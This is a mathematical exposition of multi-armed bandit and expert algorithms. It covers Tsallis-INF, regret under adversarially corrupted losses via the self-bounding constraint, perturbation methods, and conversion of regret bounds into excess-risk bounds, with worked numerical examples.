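The square root belongs to a family of penalties, called Tsallis entropies, that use the power w^α for α between 0 and 1. After suitable rescaling, α = 1 gives Hedge's penalty, which EXP3++ uses, and α = 0 gives the log-barrier, which Wei and Luo's algorithm uses. The square root, with α = 1/2, is halfway between them.

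For a general exponent and learning rate ηₜ, a worse action that trails by Δt has probability of roughly

(ηₜ Δt)^(−1/(1−α))

Matching the ideal 1/(Δ²t) in t requires ηₜ to fall like t^(−α). Matching it in Δ then requires 1/(1−α) = 2, so α = 1/2. Any other value of α needs a separate learning rate for each action, proportional to Δₖ^(1−2α), which the learner can't calculate without knowing the gaps.

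The adversarial bound also leads to the exponent α = 1/2. In round t, the change in the probabilities adds ηₜ times a sum of w^(1−α) to the bound, and the growing penalty adds a sum of w^α multiplied by the increase in 1/ηₜ. At α = 1/2 both sums are of √w, and a learning rate proportional to 1/√t gives them the same weight. With a learning rate of t^(−α), the adversarial regret grows like T^α + T^(1−α), which is smallest at α = 1/2.

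This argument assumes a learning rate that depends only on the round number. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2024), in *Adaptive Learning Rate for Follow-the-Regularized-Leader*, instead set the rate from the learner's current probabilities, so that the two contributions are about equal in every round. Then every exponent α strictly between 0 and 1 gives regret of order ln T on random losses and √T on adversarial ones. For ordinary bandits, α = 1/2 still gives the best of their bounds. Other exponents help in related problems, such as choosing among many experts who each recommend one of a few actions.

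### Simulations

Zimmert and Seldin compared both versions of Tsallis-INF with UCB1, Exp3, EXP3++, Wei and Luo's algorithm and Thompson sampling, a 1933 method that plays each action with its probability of being the best, given the losses so far. They ran each of the two main experiments 100 times for up to 10 million rounds, with several values of K and Δ.

In the first experiment, the losses were random, with mean (1 − Δ)/2 for the best action and (1 + Δ)/2 for all others. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by Tsallis-INF with reduced variance. The simpler Tsallis-INF came third, well ahead of UCB1, Exp3 and EXP3++, which did about equally well. Wei and Luo's algorithm had by far the highest regret.

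The second experiment kept the gap fixed but shifted all the mean losses by the same amount. In some phases the best action had mean loss 0 and the others Δ, and in the rest the best action had mean loss 1 − Δ and the others 1. Each phase was 1.6 times as long as the previous one. UCB1 and Thompson sampling now had almost linear regret, while the change hardly affected the other algorithms.

Simple averages are misleading here because they depend on when the learner played each action. Suppose the gap is 0.1 and, at the end of a high-loss phase, the best action has an average loss of 0.55 over 2,600 plays and a worse action has the same average over 40. Once losses are low again, ten plays at a loss of 0.1 bring the worse action's average down to 0.46, while ten plays at 0 would leave the best action's average at about 0.55. A learner that compares averages therefore switches to the worse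 action, whose average keeps falling, and can stay with it for the rest of the low-loss phase.

Tsallis-INF compares estimates of each action's total loss over all rounds. A common shift changes these estimates equally on average. The proof above also covers this environment, since it uses only the fixed gaps and not the means. Such shifts arise in "duelling bandits", where a system shows a user two items and learns only which one the user prefers. If two copies of Tsallis-INF each choose one item, each copy's chance of winning shifts with the other's choices, but the differences between items stay the same.

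A third experiment tested whether the best action has to be unique, as the theorem assumes. One action had mean loss 9/16 and all the others 7/16. Adding more copies of the best action did not increase the regret over 1,000 repetitions, which suggested that the assumption was needed only for the proof.

### What no bandit algorithm can guarantee

The adversarial bound for Tsallis-INF limits expected regret when the adversary fixes the losses in advance, but only pseudo-regret when the adversary reacts to the learner's choices. Auer and Chiang proved that this restriction is unavoidable. If a learner's pseudo-regret on random losses grows more slowly than (ln T)², then for large enough T, some fixed sequence gives it regret of order T^0.9 with probability of at least order T^(−0.1), and some adaptive adversary gives it expected regret of order T^0.8. Both regret exponents can be arbitrarily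 close to 1.

The proof uses two actions. The first always loses 1/2, and the second loses 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 otherwise. The game is split into phases, each three times as long as the one before. There are of order ln T phases, so a learner that plays the second action fewer than order (ln T)² times in all must play it fewer than order ln T times in some phase. From the start of that phase, the adversary lowers the second action's probability of losing 1 to 3/8.

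With so few plays, the probability that the learner fails to detect the change throughout the phase falls more slowly than any fixed negative power of T. When it fails, it loses about 1/8 more per round than the second action. Its earlier advantage over the second action can't make up for this, because all the earlier phases together are less than half as long as this one.

This result is compatible with low pseudo-regret because a learner that notices the change can beat both actions by playing the first before the change and the second after it. Its regret is then negative, which offsets the rare large losses in the average over all outcomes. An adaptive adversary prevents this negative regret by restoring the second action's old losses as soon as the learner has played that action more than a certain number of times.

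SAO's regret on random losses is of order (ln T)², and it has a high-probability regret bound of order √T, up to logarithms, even against adaptive adversaries. The threshold in Auer and Chiang's theorem therefore cannot be raised. A learner that needs its worst-case bound to hold with high probability in a single game has regret larger by a factor of about ln T on random data.

A second impossibility result concerns losses that are nearly the same for all actions. Let ε be the largest difference between two actions' losses in the same round. In the expert setting, regret can shrink in proportion to ε, because a loss common to all actions has no effect on Hedge. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore proved in 2016 that no bandit algorithm can achieve this. A learner that sees only a single loss of 0.83 can't tell whether it picked a poor action or all actions had high losses that round.

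Thune and Seldin (2018) showed in *Adaptation to Easy Data in Prediction with Limited Advice* that one more observation per round is enough to avoid this limit. After choosing an action, their learner also sees the loss of a second action drawn uniformly at random, without incurring that loss. It feeds K − 1 times the difference between the two losses into a second-order version of Hedge, so the part common to both losses cancels. The regret on fixed sequences is of order ε√(KT ln K), plus a term that grows roughly like T^(1/4), and no algorithm with the same information can guarantee less than 0.02·ε√(KT).

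The extra observation also removes the factor ln T on random losses, because the learner can keep checking worse actions without playing them. Thune and Seldin's bound is of order K³ε²/Δₖ for each worse action, regardless of the number of rounds. The factor K³ makes the bound very large. With ten actions, gaps of 0.1 and ε = 1, it is about 770,000, so it is useful only in games of more than 7.7 million rounds.

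### Adapting to small losses as well

Wei and Luo's algorithm already had a small-loss bound in 2018, but its worst-case regret was of order √(T ln T) for fixed K. Nguyen, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Data-dependent Bounds with T-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees*, removed the extra √(ln T) from the worst case while keeping regret of order Σₖ (ln T)/Δₖ on random losses. On adversarial losses, their regret is at most of the order of the smaller of

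√(K ln T · min(L*, T − L*)) and K^(α/2) √(KT)

where α is the exponent in the penalty. A measure of variation around a fixed loss vector can also take the place of L*.

The algorithm builds on the adaptive learning rates of Ito and colleagues, who calculated the regret from movement as if every loss were as large as possible. Nguyen and colleagues use the observed loss instead, so a round with a small loss barely changes the learning rate. Each action has its own rate, which changes only when the learner plays that action. An added log-barrier keeps the calculated regret from movement bounded when the learner plays a very unlikely action.

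With ten actions, a million rounds and L* = 1,000, the first expression is about 370, compared with 3,162 for √(KT). Leaving constants aside, it is below √(KT) only if the best action's average loss is less than 1/ln T (7% at this horizon) or more than 1 − 1/ln T (93%). The bound does not contradict Gerchinovitz and Lattimore's result, because when all actions have nearly the same loss in each round, averaging about 1/2, ε is tiny but L* is about T/2.

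### Random perturbations instead of a penalty

Follow the perturbed leader avoids calculating probabilities. In each round it subtracts a random number, divided by the learning rate, from every action's estimated total loss, and plays the action with the smallest result. Honda, Ito and Tsuchiya showed in 2023 that its regret can also grow at the right rate in T on both random and adversarial losses.

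The random numbers must occasionally be very large. A Pareto distribution with shape 2 exceeds z with probability 1/(1 + z)². If the learning rate is 1/√t, a worse action that trails by Δt needs a random number of at least about Δ√t to be chosen, which happens with probability roughly 1/(Δ²t). Shape 2 therefore gives the same rate of exploration as the square-root penalty.

The algorithm still needs 1/wₜ(k) to estimate losses, but the probability wₜ(k) has no simple formula, so the algorithm draws new sets of random numbers until the same action is chosen again. The expected number of draws is exactly 1/wₜ(k).

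*Adaptive Learning Rates with Surrogate Probability for Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader* (Lee, Honda and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantees from shape 2 to every shape above 1. It adapts the learning rate using a simple stand-in for the unknown probability, based on how far an action trails and its rank among the K actions. A refined way of redrawing the numbers keeps the average computation per round at order K ln K.

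For a fixed shape, the adversarial regret is of order √(KT), as for Tsallis-INF, but the bound for random losses is larger, of order K(ln T)/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. With ten actions, if one of the nine worse actions has a gap of 0.01 and the other eight have gaps of 0.5, K/Δ is 1,000, while the sum of 1/Δₖ in the Tsallis-INF bound is 116. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to their stand-in probabilities, which may add up to more than 1.

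## When an adversary alters some of the random losses

Suppose an adversary changes the losses in 1,000 rounds out of a million. A best-of-both-worlds algorithm's guarantee for random losses then no longer applies, and its worst-case guarantee is no stronger than if the adversary had chosen the losses in every round, even though 999,000 rounds are still random.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model for such mixtures. One of its examples is click fraud. An advertising platform chooses which ad to show and earns money when a visitor clicks. Most visitors click on each ad with some fixed probability, but a competitor can make an ad look unpopular by running bots that search for whatever triggers it and then don't click.

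In the model, each round starts with random losses for all K actions, which the adversary may then change. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any single action's loss, and the corruption level C is the sum over all rounds. The adversary may know what happened in past rounds, the current random losses and the learner's probabilities, but not which action the learner is about to draw.

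Some bandit algorithms designed for random losses permanently drop any action that looks clearly worse than another. An adversary who alters the losses in on the order of ln T early rounds can make such an algorithm drop the best action, and its regret then grows in proportion to T. Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm side by side, some of them only in a small random fraction of rounds. A copy that runs in one round in 1,000 is exposed to about a thousandth of the corruption, and its decisions can override those of copies that run more often.

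### The self-bounding constraint

Zimmert and Seldin found that Tsallis-INF needs no such machinery. Their proof uses the randomness of the losses only through a lower bound on the pseudo-regret R, so they made that lower bound the assumption. An environment satisfies the self-bounding constraint if there are an action k* with gap zero, gaps Δₖ between 0 and 1 for the others, and a constant C ≥ 0 such that

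R ≥ Σₜ Σₖ Δₖ E[wₜ(k)] − C

The inequality has to hold at the end of the game, but not before. It covers three familiar cases:

- **Independent losses** satisfy it with C = 0, because the two sides are then equal. The same is true if the mean losses shift over time but the gaps stay fixed.
- **Corrupted losses** satisfy it with twice the corruption level. The changes alter the learner's total loss by at most the corruption level, and the total loss of k* by at most the same amount. The regret against k* therefore falls by at most twice the corruption level.
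- **Every sequence** satisfies it once C reaches 2T. With losses between 0 and 1, the regret is never below −T, and the gap-weighted sum is never above T.

### Where the square root comes from

The proof for Tsallis-INF in the previous section started from Lee and Orabona's upper bound, 16 Σₜ Σ_{k≠k*} E[√wₜ(k)]/√t, and wrote R as 2R − R. With corruption it helps to write R as (1 + λ)R − λR for some λ > 0. Applying the upper bound to the first part and the constraint to the second gives

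R ≤ Σₜ Σ_{k≠k*} E[16(1 + λ)√(wₜ(k)/t) − λΔₖ wₜ(k)] + λC

Each bracket is at most 64(1 + λ)²/(λΔₖt), whatever the value of wₜ(k). Let S = 64 Σ_{k≠k*} (1 + ln T)/Δₖ. Then

R ≤ S(1 + λ)²/λ + λC = 2S + S/λ + λ(S + C)

A small λ limits the cost of corruption, but it also weakens the negative terms that keep the brackets small. The best compromise is λ = √(S/(S + C)), which gives

R ≤ 2S + 2√(S(S + C)) ≤ 4S + 2√(SC)

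The first term is the earlier bound for random losses, and corruption adds a multiple of √(SC). If C is smaller than S, corruption increases the bound by at most a constant factor. The learner doesn't need to know C or λ, and λ appears only in the proof.

With ten actions, gaps of 0.1, a million rounds and C = 1,000, the two terms are 1,243 and 1,115, ignoring constants. They total about 2,360, compared with 3,162 for √(KT). *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) replaces ln T with smaller logarithms, which lowers the total to about 1,275. The same analysis also gives the worst-case bound of order √(KT) as C grows.

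With all constants included, the gain appears only in long games. A corruption level of 1,000 gives a constant of 2,000 in the constraint. Masoudian and Seldin's bound is then about 7,650 after a million rounds, barely below the same algorithm's worst-case bound of 7,722. After 100 million rounds, their bound is about 9,900 and the worst-case bound is about 65,100.

### The same argument for experts

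In the expert setting, let N be the total weight that the learner puts on actions other than k* over the whole game. With Δ as the smallest positive gap, the constraint implies R ≥ Δ E[N] − C. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, considers any algorithm whose regret against k* is at most √(AN) + B. For every λ and N,

(1 + λ)√(AN) − λΔN ≤ (1 + λ)²A/(4λΔ)

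and choosing λ as before yields

R ≤ A/Δ + B + √(A(B + C)/Δ)

Second-order bounds for Hedge have this form. The variance of the losses under the learner's weights is at most their mean squared distance from the loss of k*, which is at most 1 − wₜ(k*), so the variances sum to at most N. For AdaHedge, A is 4 ln K and B is (4/3) ln K + 2. With K = 10, Δ = 0.1 and a constant of 2,000 in the constraint, its regret is at most about 530 however long the game lasts. Once the game exceeds roughly 115,000 rounds, this is below AdaHedge's worst-case bound.

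Ito also proved that decreasing-rate Hedge has regret of order

(ln K)/Δ + √(C ln K/Δ)

The main part of its regret bound is proportional to √(ln K) times the sum of (1 − wₜ(k*))/√t. The negative terms from the constraint outweigh this part after on the order of (ln K)/Δ² rounds if λ is 1, and later if λ is smaller. The constants are 100 for the first term and 10 for the second, so the bound is about 4,500 in the same example.

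No algorithm can improve on this order. Ito's construction starts with an easy problem with gap Δ and shrinks the gap during the first C/Δ rounds to

Δ′ = √(Δ ln K/C)

For K = 10, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the adversary lowers the gap from 0.1 to Δ′ = 0.0152 for 10,000 rounds. This takes less than 0.1 units of corruption per round, so the total is at most 1,000. At the lower gap, the learner needs about (ln K)/Δ′² = 10,000 rounds to reliably identify the best of the ten actions, so it finds that action only as the gap returns to normal. By then the regret is of order 0.0152 × 10,000, or about 152, which equals √(C ln K/Δ). A similar construction for bandits gives a lower bound of order K/Δ + √(CK/Δ) in long games, which Tsallis-INF matches up to logarithmic factors.

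### Regret on the altered or the original losses

A year before Ito's result, Amir and colleagues proved a bound of order (ln K)/Δ + C for decreasing-rate Hedge and showed that it was the best possible. Without constants, their bound in the example is 1,023 and Ito's is about 175. Both results are correct because Amir and colleagues measure regret on the original losses, while Ito measures it on the altered ones.

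Amir and colleagues' lower bound shows how much it matters whether regret is measured on the original or the altered losses. One of two actions originally loses 0 in every round and the other loses 1, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The adversary sets both losses to 0 in the first C rounds. The learner can't tell the actions apart during those rounds, so its expected regret over them is at least C/2 on the original losses. On the altered losses its regret over the same rounds is zero, because both actions have the same loss.

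Their upper bound has a short proof when the learner knows Δ. The earlier argument for Hedge with a fixed learning rate gave R ≤ (ln K)/η + (η/Δ)R. Replacing the altered losses with the original ones on the left adds at most 2C to the right, and setting η = Δ/2 then gives R ≤ 4(ln K)/Δ + 4C.

The right definition of regret depends on what the adversary changes. Bots that ignore an ad alter only what the platform observes. The platform still wants to choose the ad that real visitors prefer, so the original losses matter. Lykouris and colleagues also mention a restaurant that is temporarily less pleasant because of construction next door. Customers who go there have a worse evening, so a recommendation system should count the altered losses.

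Ito points out that the two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C. The square-root bound implies the additive one, but not the other way round, because √(C ln K/Δ) is at most the average of C and (ln K)/Δ. Only the square-root bound distinguishes Hedge from follow the leader. If an adversary replaces the losses in the first 1,000 rounds of a two-action game with the alternating sequence, follow the leader has regret of about 500 on the altered losses, while decreasing-rate Hedge has at most 26.

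How an algorithm lowers its learning rate also matters. Decreasing-rate Hedge applies the current rate to each action's total past loss. The mirror-descent version keeps each loss at the rate of the round in which it occurred, so early losses always count for more than later ones. Suppose an adversary makes the worse of two actions look better by 1 in each of the first 1,000 rounds, and the true gap is 0.1. Decreasing-rate Hedge gives the two actions equal weight again after about 11,000 rounds, when their total losses are level. With rates proportional to 1/√t, the mirror-descent version takes about 121,000 rounds. Amir and colleagues prove that the mirror-descent version's regret can be of order C/Δ, compared with C for decreasing-rate Hedge with a fixed number of actions.

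### Ties for the best action

The proofs above require a single best action. If a second action also has gap zero, its bracket has no negative term, and the sum of √(wₜ(k)/t) over the game can be of order √T. Zimmert and Seldin note that the best action must be unique only before corruption, so the adversary may create ties or change which action is best.

Ito removed the assumption for Tsallis-INF in another 2021 paper. Jin, Liu and Luo (2023), in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits*, extended this to a broad family of penalties, using a separate learning rate for each action. They bound the regret from the best actions and from the worse ones by different arguments. In place of the sum of 1/Δₖ over the worse actions, their bounds contain

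(number of best actions)/Δ + Σ 1/Δₖ

With five equally good actions and five that are worse by 0.1, this is 100 instead of 50. The bounds also include a term for how far the tied actions drift apart, which is zero for independent losses and at most C under corruption. Some later work on harder problems still makes the assumption.

### An adversary that sees the chosen action

In the bandit setting, the learner's random choice of action protects it only if the adversary has to act before that choice. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary that acts afterwards. This adversary can wait until the learner plays the best action and then make that action's loss look worse than the second-best action's. The learner then estimates that another action is best and rarely returns to the true best one, so the adversary seldom has to alter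 any more losses.

The lower the algorithm's regret on random losses, the less this attack has to change them. If its regret without an attack is R, changes that total order R can make its regret grow in proportion to T. An algorithm whose regret on random losses is of order ln T is therefore vulnerable to changes that total only order ln T. So an algorithm that isn't given C can't have a regret bound that adds a fixed power of C to a power of ln T.

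A learner that knows C can widen its margin of error for an action by C/n after n plays. It then plays each worse action about C/Δₖ more times, which adds about C to the regret, or order KC over all actions. Wang and colleagues prove that this added regret is unavoidable. If the learner doesn't know C, their algorithm has regret of order √(KT) + KC², up to logarithms. With ten actions, gaps of 0.1 and a million rounds, playing a worse action every round gives regret of 100,000, so this bound is useful only for C below about 100. In the related problem where losses are linear in known features, *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2020) shows that a simple greedy algorithm can be nearly optimal without deliberate exploration if the contexts vary enough.

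### Checking the condition

The constraint concerns the regret of the whole game, including the learner's own future choices, averaged over random outcomes that mostly never occur, so nobody can verify it in advance from the losses. But knowing a limit on the corruption from another source is enough. If a platform knows that at most 1,000 of its million page views come from bots, the constraint holds with C = 2,000, as long as the other visitors behave randomly with fixed gaps. The algorithms don't need this information, and their worst-case bounds hold whether or not the constraint does.

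The constraint also gives a weak bound for some easy sequences. Suppose the adversary may alter at most Δt/4 losses of each action by round t. The best action keeps at least half its expected lead, but C grows in proportion to T, so the bound is again of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. In the expert setting, Mourtada and Gaïffas's result for sequences with a steady lead covers this case. Zimmert and Seldin left open whether Tsallis-INF has regret of order ln T in this case.

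All the square-root bounds are for pseudo-regret. Lykouris and colleagues adapted Auer and Chiang's construction to show that this restriction matters. If a bandit algorithm has pseudo-regret of order (ln T)/Δ on random losses, then for any small fixed ε > 0, corruption of order T^ε can cause regret of order T^ε with constant probability. The regret added by corruption in a single game can therefore be proportional to C instead of √C.

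### Beyond experts and bandits

Researchers have also applied the constraint to problems where the learner sees less, or where the losses have no upper limit. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda (2022) note in *Nearly Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* that a self-bounding argument that gives regret of order R on random losses typically gives R + √(CR) under corruption.

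The square root comes from the worst-case rate √T, and other rates lead to other powers. Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most A·N^a, where N is again the expected number of plays of worse actions. By the constraint, N is at most (R + C)/Δ, so

R ≤ A((R + C)/Δ)^a

When C is much larger than R, the right side is close to A(C/Δ)^a, so the corruption level has the same exponent as T in the worst-case bound, A·T^a. The table leaves out logarithms and the number of actions.

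| Problem | Worst case | Random losses | Added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and bandits | T^(1/2) | 1/Δ | (C/Δ)^(1/2) |
| Weakly observable feedback graphs | T^(2/3) | 1/Δ² | (C/Δ)^(2/3) |
| Bandits with heavy-tailed losses, m = 3/2 | T^(2/3) | 1/Δ² | (C/Δ)^(2/3) |

A feedback graph specifies which losses the learner sees after each action. In a weakly observable graph, the learner can see the losses of some actions only by playing certain other actions, as when a factory must pay for a test to find out whether an item is faulty. Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda gave the first nearly optimal best-of-both-worlds algorithm for such graphs. In *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits*, Lee and Yoo (2026) obtain similar guarantees with random perturbations, which reduces the average computation per round to order K ln K. They still assume a unique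 best action, which they describe as a standard assumption.

Heavy-tailed losses produce extreme values so often that their variance may be infinite. Analyses usually assume that the average of |loss|^m is bounded for some m between 1 and 2. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (Zhao, Ito and Li, 2025) clips extreme losses and corrects for the resulting bias. Under the constraint, C appears in the paper's bandit bound raised to the power 1/m, which is a square root when the variance is finite (m = 2).

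In a Markov decision process, the learner's choices affect which state comes next. The constraint then has a gap for each state-action pair, weighted by how often the learner takes that action in that state. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) shows that corrupted losses satisfy the constraint with twice the corruption level, as in the bandit setting. *Best-of-Both-Worlds for Heavy-Tailed Markov Decision Processes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the constraint with heavy-tailed losses. The resulting regret on random losses is of order ln T if the learner knows the probabilities of moving between states, and (ln T)² if it must estimate them. The (ln T)² bound also requires that extreme losses are not negative on average.

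## From low regret to low error on new data

Regret measures how well a learner did on losses it has already incurred, but people who collect data often want a single predictor that will do well on cases outside the sample. Suppose a shipping company has records of 100 weather services over 10,000 days and wants to sign a contract with one of them. The company cares about how often that service will be wrong in future.

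In statistical learning theory, the risk F(x) of a predictor x is its expected loss on a new example from the same distribution as the sample. Its excess risk is F(x) minus the risk of the best predictor in the class. For a weather service, risk is the long-run error rate, and the excess risk of service k is its gap Δₖ. The distribution is unknown, so nobody can calculate these quantities from the sample, but online-to-batch conversion turns a regret bound into an upper limit on excess risk. It runs an online learner once over the sample and combines its successive choices into one predictor.

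### The basic conversion

Let the sample be n independent draws z₁, …, zₙ, and let fₜ(x) be the loss of predictor x on zₜ. The learner picks xₜ after seeing only the first t − 1 examples, so the game has T = n rounds. Let x* be the predictor with the smallest risk. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the draws are independent, zₜ is as new to xₜ as any future example would be. The expected value of fₜ(xₜ) is therefore the expected value of F(xₜ).
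2. The expected value of fₜ(x*) is F(x*). Subtracting this and adding up the rounds shows that the expected sum of F(xₜ) − F(x*) equals the learner's expected regret against x*.
3. Let x̄ be the average of x₁, …, xₙ. If F is convex, F(x̄) is at most the average of the F(xₜ).

Together these steps give

E[F(x̄)] − F(x*) ≤ E[Regret against x*]/n

The regret here is measured against the predictor with the smallest expected loss, so a bound on pseudo-regret is enough. In *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms* (2001; full version 2004), Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile showed that low regret can be converted into low error on new data for arbitrary online algorithms. Orabona traces the averaging step to a 1999 paper on absolute loss.

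Inferring low error on new data from low regret requires the examples to be independent. If every example were a copy of the first, a learner could have almost no regret and still predict poorly on different ones. Each predictor must also be chosen before the example used to test it is seen. The final predictor's loss on the sample is therefore not a fair estimate of its risk, because that predictor depends on all n examples.

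Convexity matters only in the third step. In the expert setting, xₜ is a vector of weights and F is linear, so the company can average the weights and choose a service at random with the resulting probabilities. If F is not convex, drawing one of x₁, …, xₙ uniformly at random gives an expected excess risk equal to the expected regret divided by n. Because this is an equality, it cannot be tightened, and later improvements change the algorithm or the weights instead.

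Another option is to run the learner on half the sample and use the other half to choose among its predictors. In Orabona's bound for this method, the choice adds 8√(ln(n/δ)/n) to the excess risk, where 2δ is the probability that the bound fails. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this term is 0.30, which is too large to be useful here.

### From regret bounds to rates

Dividing each earlier regret bound by n gives a bound on excess risk. The table omits constants, and the Bernstein row also omits B and the number of actions.

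| Setting | Regret | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, any losses | √(n ln K) | √((ln K)/n) |
| Experts, best action has risk L | √(nL ln K) + ln K | √(L(ln K)/n) + (ln K)/n |
| Experts, gap Δ | (ln K)/Δ | (ln K)/(Δn) |
| Experts, gap Δ and corruption level C | (ln K)/Δ + C | (ln K)/(Δn) + C/n |
| Bernstein condition, exponent β | n^((1−β)/(2−β)) | n^(−1/(2−β)) |
| Bandits, gaps Δₖ | Σₖ (ln n)/Δₖ | Σₖ (ln n)/(Δₖn) |
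| Smooth convex losses, noise variance σ² | Dσ√n + sD² + DG | Dσ/√n + (sD² + DG)/n |
| μ-strongly convex losses | G²(ln n)/μ | G²(ln n)/(μn) |

In the corruption row, an adversary has altered some of the sample but not the future data. The relevant regret is therefore measured on the original losses, and C appears linearly in the bound rather than under a square root.

Suppose the best of the 100 services has risk L = 0.005, so that its expected number of errors over 10,000 days is 50. For a fixed learning rate, Hedge's small-loss bound is linear in the best action's total loss, so the expected total of 50 can replace the actual one. Dividing the regret bound of 26 by 10,000 gives an excess risk of at most 0.0026, compared with 0.015 from the worst-case bound of 152. The company's expected error rate is therefore at most 0.0076, compared with 0.020 under the worst-case bound. To guarantee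 an excess risk of 0.0026 from the worst-case bound, the company would need about 340,000 days of records.

Under the Bernstein condition with β = 1/2, the rate at n = 10,000 is about 0.002, compared with 0.01 for β = 0 and 0.0001 for β = 1. Koolen and colleagues compare this rate with that of empirical risk minimisation, the standard method of picking the predictor with the smallest total loss on the sample. For sufficiently simple classes of predictors, the known rate for empirical risk minimisation is the same up to a factor of ln n.

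### Guarantees for a single sample

The basic conversion limits excess risk on average over all possible samples, but the company has only one. For a single sample, the obvious approach is to bound how far the learner's total loss can fall below the total of its risks. The differences F(xₜ) − fₜ(xₜ) have mean zero given the past, and the Hoeffding–Azuma inequality limits their sum. Applying it to the learner and to x*, Orabona shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess risk of x₁, …, xₙ is at most

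Regret bound/n + 2√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.065, 25 times the small-loss bound of 0.0026. Using the small-loss bound therefore reduces the total only from 0.080 to about 0.068.

The Hoeffding–Azuma inequality allows for losses that vary as much as possible within their range. A learner that errs on about 1% of days has a total loss that varies much less. The learner and x* also incur their losses on the same examples, so only the difference between those losses matters.

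Let ρₜ = F(xₜ) − F(x*) be the excess risk of xₜ, S the sum of the ρₜ, and R the regret against x* on the actual sample. Let V be the sum over rounds of the expected squared loss difference between xₜ and x*, given the past. If V were known in advance, Freedman's inequality, which takes variance into account, would give

S ≤ R + √(2V ln(1/δ)) + (4/3) ln(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ. As V is random, the proof applies the inequality at a series of values, each twice the last. This doubles V in the bound and replaces ln(1/δ) with roughly ln((ln n)/δ).

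Under the Bernstein condition with β = 1, V is at most BS, so S appears on both sides. Another self-bounding argument gives, apart from that small correction,

S ≤ 2R + (2B + 8/3) ln(1/δ)

If R stays bounded, every term shrinks like 1/n after we divide by n. Strongly convex losses are a special case with B = 2G²/μ, because the excess risk of x is at least (μ/2)‖x − x*‖² and the squared difference in loss is at most G²‖x − x*‖².

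When losses are small, V is at most S + 2nL. For the 100 services, the excess risk is at most about 0.012 with all the constants included and a failure probability of 1%. This bound is more than four times the bound on the average, but less than a fifth of 0.068.

Zhang introduced data-dependent bounds of this kind in 2005. That year, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile proved the strongest bound then known for predictors selected from an online run, in *Improved Risk Tail Bounds for On-Line Algorithms*. The full version followed in 2008. Kakade and Tewari applied Freedman's inequality to strongly convex losses at about the same time.

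This argument works only if every ρₜ is nonnegative, which can fail when the learner mixes predictors. Suppose one predictor always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and the outcome is always 1/2. Under squared error each predictor loses 1/4, but their average loses nothing, so its excess risk is −1/4. Rounds like this can offset rounds with high excess risk, so S can be small even if V is large. *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022) explains that Freedman's inequality can then leave a term of order 1/√n, and cites a 2007 result by Audibert for exponentially weighted averages.

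Two later papers deal with exp-concave losses. *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning* (2016) converts logarithmic regret into a high-probability bound for general exp-concave online learners, whereas an earlier proof worked only for the online Newton step. The resulting rate is of order (ln n)/n for fixed d and α. *High-Probability Risk Bounds via Sequential Predictors* (2023) shows how to modify any algorithm with regret at most R for α-exp-concave losses so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its excess risk is of order

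(R + γ ln(1/δ))/n, with γ = 4 max(1/α, m)

where m is the largest possible difference between two losses. With α = m = 1 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 0.0018 at n = 10,000, leaving out the constant in front. The result also settled a question about logistic regression that had reopened when researchers found an error in an earlier conversion.

### What the conversion loses

An average includes the learner's early choices, which were made with little data. Suppose the best service's expected error rate is 0.1 lower than that of each other service. After 10,000 days, the probability that some other service has the fewest errors is at most 99·exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If the company picks the service with the fewest errors, its expected excess risk is no larger than this bound.

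An online learner starts with no information, so with equal initial weights its first choice has an excess risk of 0.099. That choice has weight 1/10,000 in the average, so the average has an excess risk of at least about 10⁻⁵, however well the learner does later. More generally, a fixed gap makes the error of the empirically best predictor fall exponentially with n, while averaging cannot do better than order 1/n. This is consistent with the Bernstein rate being the best possible in general, because the hardest distribution for that rate can change with n.

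Averaging also explains why many converted bounds contain a logarithm. If the predictor in round t has excess risk c/t, the last predictor has excess risk c/n, but the average over all rounds is about c(ln n)/n. For strongly convex losses, weighting the predictor in round t in proportion to t removes the logarithm. In the example above, the weighted average is 2c/(n + 1).

In logistic regression, the logarithm comes from the online problem itself. The learner predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from d features and competes with linear predictors whose coefficient vectors have length at most B. An algorithm that predicts with a single such predictor in each round can have regret of order √n once B is of order ln n. Better algorithms mix the probabilities that many linear predictors assign. The average of those mixtures is a valid prediction, and the loss is convex in the predicted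 probability, so the conversion applies.

Di Gennaro, Chakraborty and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Efficient Logistic Regression with Mixture of Sigmoids*, analyse a version of Hedge that starts from a Gaussian distribution over coefficient vectors. For feature vectors of length at most 1, its regret is at most

(d/2) ln(1 + B²n/(4d)) + 1/2

*Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) points out that the factor ln n is optimal in the online setting. But in work separate from their analysis of Hedge, Mourtada and Gaïffas found a predictor for a fixed sample with excess risk of order (d + B²)/n, without this factor. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the logarithm in their converted bound is therefore suboptimal.

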